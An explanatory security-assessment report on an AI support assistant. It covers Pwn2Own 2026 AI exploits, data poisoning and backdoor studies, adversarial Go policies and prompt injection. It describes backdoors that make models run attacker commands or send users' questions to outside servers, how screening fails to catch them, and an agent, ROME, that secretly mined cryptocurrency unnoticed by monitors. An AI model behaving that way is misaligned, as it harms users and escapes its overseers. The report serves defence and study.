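At the Berlin contest in May 2026, researchers demonstrated 47 new flaws in all products and earned $1,298,250, as Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, reports. The products included Windows and Microsoft Exchange as well as four categories of AI software. The daily results give these outcomes for the AI categories, leaving out one entry that the contestants withdrew:

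| Category | Products attacked | Attempts | All flaws new | Some flaws already known | All flaws already known | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Claude Code and Claude Desktop, Codex, Cursor | 11 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Local inference | LiteLLM, LM Studio, Ollama | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| NVIDIA | Container Toolkit, Megatron Bridge | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AI databases | Chroma, Oracle Autonomous AI Database | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
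| Total | | 26 | 14 | 2 | 7 | 3 |

The attacks worked on stage in 23 of 26 attempts. In a tally of the daily results, 26 of the 47 new flaws were in AI products.

Many of the flaws belonged to familiar types. According to Childs, one contestant broke into the vector database Chroma with an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its storage space, and a race condition, in which the outcome depends on the timing of two operations. The same contestant used path traversal against Megatron Bridge, which converts models between Hugging Face's format and NVIDIA's.

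Seven attempts on AI products used only flaws that the vendor or an earlier contestant already knew about, while no attempt on the other products did. These attempts won less money, but they still worked on fully updated software, so the flaws were just as dangerous to users as new ones. They also show that several people can find the same flaw independently, and one of them could be an attacker.

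All four attempts on Anthropic's products were duplicates. Researchers may have already found most of the easy flaws in those products, or many contestants may simply have looked in the same place. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) somewhat supports the second explanation, since it describes the teams' flaws in Claude Code as similar and stresses the role of luck in the draw.

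### Comparison with 2025 and later patches

The 2025 Pwn2Own contest in Berlin was the first with an AI category. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) reports 28 new flaws, seven of them in AI products. Of the ten attempts on AI products, four used only new flaws, four used flaws in NVIDIA's Triton inference server that NVIDIA already knew about but had not yet patched, and two failed.

The share of new flaws that were in AI products rose from a quarter to just over half. This is poor evidence that AI products became less secure, because the organiser had split the single AI category into four and added targets such as coding agents. More prizes for AI flaws would have attracted more researchers even if the products' security had not changed.

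Vendors have 90 days to release patches before the Zero Day Initiative publishes the technical details. At least two of the 2026 flaws, both in Codex, have since become public with fixes. One is the Compass Security flaw. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes the other, which was in how Codex handled configuration files. Each could let an attacker run code with the user's permissions, but only if the user opened something malicious. Both notices came out 100 days after the flaws were reported to OpenAI. Two of the 2025 flaws also have public records: a critical flaw in the database Redis and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw that let a container take control of its host.

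### What a contest cannot measure

Pwn2Own proves that particular products had exploitable flaws, but it does not show how common such flaws are. Researchers choose their targets and prepare for weeks, and nobody counts those who looked for a flaw and gave up. The organiser also had more submissions than it could accept.

A product that nobody attacked in the contest may still have flaws. Contestants attacked only 10 of the 13 available AI targets, and Trend Micro points out that frequently updated software such as Ollama is an unattractive target because an update can ruin weeks of work. A product that was successfully attacked may also have more flaws than the winning attack revealed. Teams that attacked Megatron Bridge reported finding many more exploits than they needed.

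Trend Micro sells security products, which gives it a reason to make the results sound alarming. Within days of the contest, and before the vendors released patches, it released nine network filters for its customers, four of them for LiteLLM. Its account of the contest concludes that every AI product that was hacked had accepted input from an outside tool or protocol without checking it. But its staff attended only some of the disclosures, so this claim goes beyond what they saw. The account also lists Oracle's AI database among the products that were hacked, while the daily results list that attempt as a failure.

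### How AI changes the pace

Most of the 2026 contestants used AI in some way. In the disclosures that a Trend Micro researcher attended, every team had used a language model, often just to write the required paper. Many had also used coding agents to look for flaws. Those teams all reported a high rate of false alarms, but the researcher thought the agents' speed made up for it.

The number of published flaws has risen quickly. Google's security researchers counted 5,045 in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). By mid-November, the year's total had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

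Attackers exploit few of the flaws that are published. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report from the security-data company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) identified 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. That is equal to about 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the same period, down from 2.7% in late 2023.

The 1.4% is not the chance that attackers will eventually use a newly published flaw. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after publication, so the two groups contain partly different flaws. The danger also grew slightly even though the percentage fell, because exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous half-year while published flaws rose by 45%.

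Attackers began exploiting 23% of the 495 flaws on or before the day each was published, so a company that relies on patches could have been too late even if it patched the same day. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products such as gateways, agents and tools for building models.

It is unclear whether the flaws that AI discovers are unusually dangerous. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's finding that half of them allow an attacker to run code remotely. Yet Garrity found evidence of exploitation for only 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall rate. These findings are compatible, because a flaw can allow an attacker to run code remotely even if no attacker has used it yet.

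Google's researchers attribute the growth in exploitation mainly to flaws that already have patches. They suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare a program's old and new versions and work out what the patch fixed than to find a new flaw. Companies that install patches late are therefore in more danger than before.

### The backlog of unpatched findings

AI can also find possible flaws faster than people can check and repair them. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its models to look for flaws in widely used software. Anthropic (2026) reports that the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the software's maintainers and knew of patches for 629.

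Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a lower figure for repairs, citing Garrity's analysis of Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger listed 217 findings as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are findings whose ledger status is "fixed", while the 629 include every finding for which maintainers have released a patch. Even by Anthropic's count, about seven in eight reported findings had no known patch.

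The backlog probably contains fewer real flaws than these numbers suggest. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the findings to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, assessed 25 of the reports he received and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones. The 94.2% also includes real flaws that somebody had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

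Many reports are also too recent to judge fairly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) records that the ledger grew by 4,613 findings between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked "fixed" rose by only 15. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, as Cornelißen notes, and its harsh headline is partly advertising. But Anthropic itself says human review limits the process.

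Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 over the same two months. VulnCheck had predicted this, reasoning that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover the same flaw. In an earlier review of the ledger, VulnCheck had noticed several flaws that were patched before Anthropic reported them.

For the shop chain, this means a component with no publicly reported flaws may still have some that its maintainers already know about. The company can't do much to get them fixed faster, but it can favour components whose maintainers have time to respond.

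### Estimating exposure

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much it can help to patch faster. Suppose the support assistant depends on 12 components, each with three serious flaws a year, and the company installs each patch five days after its release.

The company then has 12 × 3 × 5 = 180 component-days of exposure a year, where a component-day is one day on which one flaw is open in one component. Dividing by 365 gives an average of 0.49 open flaws at any moment. If flaws arrive independently and at a steady rate, the number open at once follows a Poisson distribution. The chance that none is open is then e^(−0.49), or about 61%, so the chance that at least one is open is about 39%.

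This counts only the days after a patch comes out. If attackers discover a tenth of the flaws 60 days before the patch, that adds 36 × 0.1 × 60 = 216 component-days a year, more than the 180 from slow patching.

| Days to install a patch | Component-days after release | Chance that a flaw with a patch is open | Chance including flaws that attackers found first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 45% |
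| 1 | 36 | 9% | 50% |
| 3 | 108 | 26% | 59% |
| 5 | 180 | 39% | 66% |
| 30 | 1,080 | 95% | 97% |

Patching within five days instead of 30 makes a large difference, and so does patching within one day instead of five. A US government directive asks federal agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. But patching can never bring the last column below 45%, because those 216 days pass before a patch is available.

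An open flaw leads to a break-in only if an attacker knows about it, can reach it and wants something from this particular company. The assumption that flaws arrive independently is also too simple, because projects copy code from each other and several components can turn out to have the same flaw on the same day. If flaws arrive in groups but their yearly number stays the same, the company has more days with no open flaw and some days with several.

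### Limiting the damage from an unknown flaw

Segmentation, which means dividing a network so that each machine can connect only to those it needs, works against flaws nobody has reported. If outsiders can reach only four of the 12 components, the exposure to outsiders falls by two-thirds. With five-day patching, the chance in the last column drops from 66% to about 30%, lower than the company could achieve by installing every patch immediately.

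The real improvement would be smaller, because someone who breaks into one of the four reachable components may be able to attack the others from there. Customers' emails also pass through several components that accept no outside connections, and a malicious email could exploit a flaw in any program that reads it.

Least privilege, or giving each component only the permissions it needs, limits what an intruder gains but does not make a break-in less likely. If the payment system refuses refunds above a fixed amount, an intruder who exploits an unknown flaw in the inference engine still cannot issue a larger one. The payment system has to enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls the assistant's software could remove a limit set in that software.

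Monitoring gives an intruder less time to act. It can detect attacks that use unknown flaws, because many attacks end in the same few unusual actions. Trend Micro recommends raising an alert when an AI agent's process unexpectedly opens a command shell, and tracking changes to files in the folders where the agent can write. Trend Micro sells tools for both, but the advice is sound whoever supplies the tools. Monitoring is less effective against an intruder who does only what the component normally does. For example, an intruder who reads customers' emails inside the inference engine may trigger no alert unless copies leave the network.

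The assessor can test all three measures without finding a zero-day. With the company's permission, a tester starts with control of one component, as if an intruder had got in through an unknown flaw. The tester tries to reach the ticket database, the stored keys and the refund tool, while the assessor records how far the tester gets and how long the staff take to notice. Repeating this for each component that outsiders can reach shows which one would be the worst for an intruder to control.

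The company should also decide in advance who may switch off a component when a flaw becomes public before a patch is available. If a serious flaw in the refund tool is disclosed on a Saturday night, the employee on duty needs the authority to disable the tool, and customers need another way to ask for their money.

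## Checking what shaped the model during training

The same parameters produce the assistant's good and bad answers, so the shop chain cannot switch off one thing the model has learned the way it can switch off the refund tool and keep answering emails. The assessor therefore has to find out which data shaped those parameters, where it came from and who could have changed it before training.

### How data becomes behaviour

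A single training example changes the parameters only slightly and rarely matters. But when many examples share a feature, the changes add up, and the model links that feature with the output that accompanied it. Suppose the shop chain's staff nearly always gave refunds to customers who mentioned a broken zip. A model trained on their old tickets will probably favour refunds for broken zips, although nobody wrote such a rule.

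Anyone who can write to the training data can influence the product without touching its code. A dishonest programmer usually has to get a change past colleagues who review it line by line, but hardly anyone reviews training data that way because there is too much of it. The influence is indirect, though. An attacker who contributes a few documents cannot see the rest of the data or be sure what the model will learn from the mixture.

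Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by their effect. Availability poisoning makes the whole model worse, for example by causing a spam filter to block ordinary mail. Developers usually notice because the model's scores on standard tests fall.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer only in a few chosen cases, such as photographs of one person, so standard scores barely change. A test reveals the problem only if it includes one of those cases. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

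Backdoor poisoning makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. Researchers first demonstrated it in 2017, using a small patch that made an image classifier give the wrong answer for any picture containing it. In the support assistant, availability poisoning might produce garbled replies, targeted poisoning might make it refuse every refund for one product, and a backdoor might make it approve any refund when the email contains a certain phrase.

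### Altering what developers collect from the web

Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get bad data into a training set, and studied only the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on ten popular datasets, most of which contained captioned images.

These datasets contained lists of web addresses instead of images, so every user had to download the images separately. Some of the addresses had lapsed since the maintainers made the lists, and anyone could buy them and choose what later users received. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. The researchers bought a few addresses, served no images from them, and recorded over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

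They then simulated an attack on their own copy of one dataset. Altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, changed the model's classification of a chosen image in 60% of cases. Wikipedia had a related weakness because it published copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, and a copy could preserve a malicious edit that volunteers removed minutes later.

These openings have been at least partly closed. After the researchers informed them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added a way to verify downloads. Three datasets released after the research first became public still lacked one.

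Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, describe another way to poison training data, through the public discussion areas of other people's websites. They point out that developers filter web data before training, so a planted comment may never reach the model, and they built a method for estimating how much planted text would get through. Most poisoning experiments skip the filtering and put the bad data straight into the training set, so they show what it does once it is there but reveal little about how hard it is to get it there.

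### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that a few bad documents can affect a model even when its training collection is enormous. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on more text, as is normal, with training sets ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

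The hidden behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the training data made almost no difference.

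The finding that 250 documents were enough may not hold for other behaviours or models. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it straight after pre-training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The largest model they tested was also small compared with those of leading AI companies.

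A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous hidden behaviour, in which the model issues a command that would let the attacker run code on the user's machine. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer, and tracked the behaviour through these later stages.

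The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts per request and counted a success if at least one attempt contained the command. The largest agent succeeded on 92.7% of requests with a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, and on 10.5% with an unusual trigger that somebody would have to plant. The smallest agent's rates were 13.1% and 2.1%, respectively. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.

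This backdoor needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish one. A share of 0.1% was roughly half a million. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500, the largest agent's success rate with the unusual trigger fell to 1.4%, though this result comes from a single training run. Both studies suggest that larger models are no safer, but the figure of 250 depends on what the attacker wants the model to do.

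### Fine-tuning examples, labels and ratings

Fewer strangers can write to a fine-tuning set than to the web, but developers buy some examples from contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, although researchers have barely studied how feasible that is. When Souly and colleagues repeated their experiment with fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

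A small number of poisoned examples can be enough. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500 (2%) bypassed the refusals more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present.

Purchased labels are a simpler target. Many predictive models learn from examples labeled by paid workers, and a dishonest worker can mislabel some of them. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker may need to corrupt a large share of the labels to ruin a whole model, but a handful of wrong labels can change its answer in a chosen case. Checking the labels does not rule out poisoning, because some attacks use altered examples with correct labels.

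Preference ratings, in which people compare a model's answers, seem harder to poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr in which attackers who controlled less than about 5% of the ratings failed to create a backdoor that worked for every kind of request. One dishonest rater among hundreds would probably control less than that, but a company that supplies all of a developer's ratings would exceed it.

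### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks, the scoring program and any tools the model can use form the training environment. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that poisoned prompts alone can plant a backdoor when a program checks the answers.

A clean environment can also strengthen a backdoor that was already there. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to plant a weak backdoor in an open model, Qwen3-8B, and in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The backdoor made the models send the user's question to an outside server. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. Afterwards they did it 40% to 98% of the time on the kinds of task used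 in training, and 13% to 30% of the time on new kinds.

The server returned correct answers, so attempts that used it scored higher and training reinforced using it, even though the researchers had not changed the reinforcement-learning data or the scoring. Qwen3-8B never contacted the server in the first 144 training steps, but did so almost every time by step 300. A developer who checked the model only early in training would have missed the change.

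Such an attack needs a training environment that lets the model connect to the internet, and a server that stays online throughout. Blocking unnecessary connections during training would therefore stop this version, whatever the model had learned earlier. The attack also failed when the researchers planted less poison at the start.

The server could also influence answers that did not involve it. Adding product recommendations to the server's replies raised Qwen3-8B's mentions of one 3D-printer brand from 7% to 68% on questions the model had never seen. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to repeat the recommendations, which suggests that safety training can block some of these effects, but the model still sent out users' questions.

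Models can also develop dangerous behaviour during reinforcement learning without an attacker. Lai and colleagues describe how ROME, an agent that Alibaba was training, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's training monitors did not detect this, and the company found out from firewall alerts.

### Downloaded models and later training

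A company that downloads a model inherits the risks of every earlier stage, usually without seeing the training data. The publisher may also have altered the parameters directly, which a safe file format does not prevent.

Many companies fine-tune a downloaded model on their own clean data, and it would be convenient if that removed any hidden behaviour. The experiments disagree:

| Study | Where the backdoor entered | Clean training afterwards | Result |
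|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pre-training | More pre-training | The backdoor weakened slowly |
| Hu and colleagues | Pre-training | Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | It appeared after fine-tuning and mostly persisted |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Fine-tuning | Preference training | It stopped working |
| Lai and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | It became much stronger |

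The difference probably depends on whether the later training discourages the hidden behaviour. Preference training for harmlessness directly opposes a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the hidden behaviour improved the model's score. Training on ordinary customer-service tickets would neither discourage nor reward a hidden behaviour, so the shop chain cannot assume that fine-tuning has removed one from its model.

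Hu and colleagues' backdoor rarely worked straight after pre-training, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the agent would run. After clean fine-tuning, the success rate was 92.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger. Testing only the downloaded model could therefore miss a backdoor that the same test might find in the finished assistant.

Removing a known backdoor is also difficult, and no method works reliably on backdoors in general. Preference training succeeded in one of these experiments, so *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) is somewhat too pessimistic when it states that nobody yet knows an effective way to remove a backdoor from a deployed model. The paper instead proposes rewriting the data before training, so that the useful content remains and the poison loses its effect.

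### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which adding clean data strengthened poison, though it should weaken poison or have no effect. They used 5,000 lists of numbers that a model had written while instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and each was a reply to a request that included a particular user name.

Qwen3-8B never answered in German after fine-tuning on these lists alone. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, in reply to requests that contained other names or no name. The model trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question included the particular name, and never otherwise. Repeating the original lists for the same number of training steps did not produce this behavior.

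The likely reason is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. Every one has both the number task and the name, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Clean examples have the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the fraction of the hidden trait that the model shows when the trigger is present:

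L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

The number of poisoned examples is p, and the number of clean ones is n. The similarity q ranges from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean data of the same kind. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and about 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated, L stays at about 3%.

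The formula reproduces the general pattern, but it is only a hypothesis about what happens inside the model. It does not explain why a very large amount of poison sometimes works without any clean data.

The effect also occurred in an image classifier and in a test of harmful answers. In that test, Qwen3-8B learned from examples of cheating on tasks, paired with an instruction that invited the cheating. Under that instruction, it gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. When most of the examples were clean, the rate under that instruction rose to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal instruction stayed near the original model's.

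The language experiments used two small models, and nearly all the experiments trained only a small set of added parameters. Clean data of a different kind usually had little or no effect. Even so, the results undermine the common company procedure of testing each new batch of data separately and approving it if nothing bad happens, because a batch that is harmless alone can be harmful in the final mixture.

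### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already poisoned two of the image datasets through expired web addresses, and found none. Their search covered only this method and ended in 2022.

Vassilev and colleagues list three documented attacks on real systems. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive messages, and Microsoft took it down within a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to confuse Gmail's spam filter. Attackers also submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, to make it misclassify that family.

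All three systems kept learning after release, which let the attackers supply training data just by using the service. None of the cases shows that anyone has poisoned a large language model before release. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a successful backdoor would be very hard to notice.

### What a spot check can find

Auditors may want to read a random sample of the training data. Suppose 250 of its 100 million documents are bad, and the auditors read 100,000. Each bad document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample misses all 250 is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%, so the auditors have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one.

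That figure assumes that reviewers recognise every bad document they read. The next table relaxes the assumption:

| Documents read | Reviewers recognise all bad documents | Half | One in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 22% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 million | 92% | 71% | 22% |
| 10 million | Over 99% | Over 99% | 92% |

Finding no bad documents in a sample is weak evidence that the whole collection is clean. Even if perfect reviewers find nothing bad in a sample of 100,000 documents, they can be 95% confident only that the whole collection has fewer than about 3,000 bad ones. That is 12 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

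Software can read the whole collection rather than a sample, but it still has to recognise the poison. Some poison, such as pages of gibberish, is easy to recognise, while Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers would look innocent to any reader.

Lai and colleagues tried two automated reviewers on a 1% sample of transcripts from reinforcement learning. Llama Guard, a filter for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 transcripts, but none for contacting the outside server. A language model with repeatedly improved instructions flagged 22, one of them correctly. Both reviewers were looking for general harm. The researchers think a reviewer that looked specifically for unusual tool use would probably have caught the behaviour, so a company should tell its reviewers what the model is and isn't supposed to do.

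Screening has also performed poorly in other tests. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two sets of training data that contained the same false facts, though one set made models behave much worse. Neither text filters nor detectors based on the model's own reactions to the text could identify the more dangerous set. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

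### Records, hashes and limits on sources

A provenance record shows where each item came from, when it arrived and who has changed it since, but not whether it is bad. The record is mainly useful after somebody finds a poisoned document and the company needs to locate everything else from the same source. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods for tracing a model's misbehaviour back to the examples that caused it.

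The checksums (hashes) used for version pinning also work for training data. When a dataset's maintainers publish hashes, users can check that they have downloaded the same data the maintainers saw. This defeats an attacker who takes over a lapsed web address and changes its content, but it doesn't detect a page that was malicious from the beginning.

Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2022 download of one dataset of about 400 million images with the original and found that roughly 175 million images had changed noticeably. They found no sign of an attack, but a strict hash check would have discarded all of the changed images. This loss of data may help explain why some datasets still lack hashes.

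A company can also limit how much each source contributes. Souly and colleagues' finding suggests that this limit should be a fixed number of documents, not a percentage. A cap of 0.1% would let one source supply 100,000 documents to a collection of 100 million. For sites that anyone can edit, Carlini and colleagues recommend a delay before new text enters a dataset, so that moderators have time to remove malicious edits. These measures don't stop an attacker who uses many accounts or is willing to wait.

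### Testing the finished model

Tests of the trained model are good at finding broad damage. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, standard safety tests can detect the general misbehaviour that its screening methods missed. Testing is much less effective when the behaviour depends on a trigger. After pre-training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general tests and a clean model averaged 58.3%, so the scores did not reveal the backdoor.

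Researchers have built tools that search for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Some try to reconstruct the trigger by finding a small change to the input that reliably alters the model's answers. Others examine the model's internal activity or train a second model to distinguish clean models from poisoned ones.

Vassilev and colleagues find serious limits in all of them. Most were designed for image classifiers and for triggers that always look the same. The second-model approach can require training thousands of models for comparison. One theoretical result shows that a defender can't distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary pattern in the data without assuming something about the attack. Finding a backdoor gives the assessor important information, but a search that finds nothing is very weak evidence that the model has none.

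Hu and colleagues therefore recommend watching what an agent does as well. In their experiment, the agent had to issue a particular kind of command before any harm occurred, whatever the trigger. Software outside the model can block such commands or ask a person to approve them.

### Checks for the support assistant

The shop chain cannot audit the data its downloaded model was trained on, because it does not have that data. It can get the file from the developer's own page, compare the hash with the published one and record both. This rules out tampering by a third party along the way. The assessor should also read what the developer discloses about its data sources, and state plainly in the assessment that pre-training remains unchecked.

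The company has all of the old tickets, so it can check a random sample of them. Suppose there are 20,000. If 250 are bad, a random check of 500 has about a 99.8% chance of finding at least one, provided the reviewers recognise it. If only 50 are bad, the chance falls to about 72%. Spot checks are therefore far more useful here than on web data, although 90 bad examples were enough in one of the fine-tuning experiments.

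The company can improve on random sampling by using what it knows about each ticket. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the staff's replies, so an employee who wrote replies had more influence on it than a customer who wrote complaints. The assessor can group tickets by employee, look for unusual refund decisions, and compare them with the payment records. Limiting the number of tickets from any one customer or employee would reduce each person's influence.

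Clarke and colleagues' results suggest also checking the training data for incidental marks that coincide with a difference in behaviour. For example, one branch of the chain might have a very loose refund policy, and its tickets might all carry a header from an old help-desk program. If the other branches' tickets lack the header and follow the normal policy, the model could learn to be generous whenever it sees the header, even with no attacker involved. Anyone who later learned of the link could exploit it. Removing such marks before training takes little effort, and Clarke and colleagues suggest it as a possible defence, but they have not tested it.

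The assessor should then test the assistant after the last stage of training, with its tools connected. One useful test is to send the same emails to the assistant and to the original downloaded model, with the same system prompt. Large differences in refund decisions show what the tickets changed, and a person can judge whether each change makes sense. The test will miss a backdoor whose trigger is not in the emails. It may also miss one that was already in the downloaded model, because that backdoor may affect both models equally.

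For those cases, the company has to rely on controls that do not depend on what the model learned. The payment system's refund limit works against both backdoors and intruders. The company can also compare each refund request with the order before paying it, and send the request to an employee if the customer never bought the item or has already received a refund.

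## Testing what the deployed system reads and does

An attacker can also make the assistant misbehave through its input, without having influenced its training. The assessor can test for this on the finished system as often as the budget allows, but anyone with an email account can also try such attacks on it.

### Evasion of image classifiers

Much of the early research on such attacks concerned evasion, in which small changes to a picture make an image classifier mislabel it.

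A simplified classifier shows how this is possible. Suppose it multiplies each number in the image by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker changes every number by at most ε, the score can change by up to ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If they range from 0 to 1 and the weights average 0.01 in size, changing each number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, can move the score by about 5.9. Each change is invisible, but together they can easily change the label. Small changes can also add up in real classifiers, which are more complicated.

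Researchers have proposed many defences, and most failed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Detectors for altered images helped little, because an attacker could fool the classifier and the detector at once. Training the classifier on a fixed set of altered images also failed against new alterations.

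In one approach that gave meaningful protection, developers searched for the most damaging alterations throughout training and taught the model to resist them. This protected only against the types of alteration they searched for, so a model that resists faint changes to every pixel may still misread a sign with a sticker on it.

Evasion would affect the shop chain if it used a classifier to check customers' photos of damaged goods. Even then, a fraudster would probably find it easier to send a photo of somebody else's broken zip than to alter an image to fool the classifier.

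### Opponents that beat strong Go programs

Research on the board game Go suggests that these failures do not disappear as models become more capable. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to defeat KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, although it did not play Go well. It led KataGo into serious blunders, mostly by making it misjudge a ring-shaped group of stones that was about to be captured. The same strategy worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

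Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Go should be an easy case for a defender, because legal moves are limited and amateurs can quickly learn to avoid the trap.

KataGo's developer had added examples of the trap to its training, and the improved program never lost to the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues then trained that opponent further against the improved program, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence. After this training, the opponent won up to 92% of its games.

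For the next defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for new weaknesses and the program learned to resist them. A newly adapted attacker still won 90% of games. In case the original design was to blame, they also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, but it fell into the same kind of trap.

The defences had some effect. When the program from the nine-round experiment searched very deeply before each move, the last attacker's win rate fell to 42%. Attackers also needed more computing power as the program searched more deeply. But testing only against the old attack would have made the defence look almost perfect.

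### Instructions and data in one stream of text

Attackers can manipulate language models with ordinary sentences. Before each reply, the support assistant's software joins the system prompt, the customer notes, the order details and the email into one sequence of tokens. Markers may show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority. But the model processes every token with the same computation, so this priority is a learned tendency that no separate mechanism enforces. If text in an email resembles an instruction from the company, the model may follow it.

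In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that the system will read, such as a web page or a document. The attacker may have no access to the system.

The obvious comparison is SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack in which text that a visitor types changes a database query. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the query and the visitor's text separately.

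In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, its technical director for platforms research, who publishes as David C, argued that a language model has no equivalent of a parameterised query, because it only ever predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to prefer some instructions, mark outside text as data or try to detect attacks. He thinks there may never be a complete fix, because all of these methods add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make.

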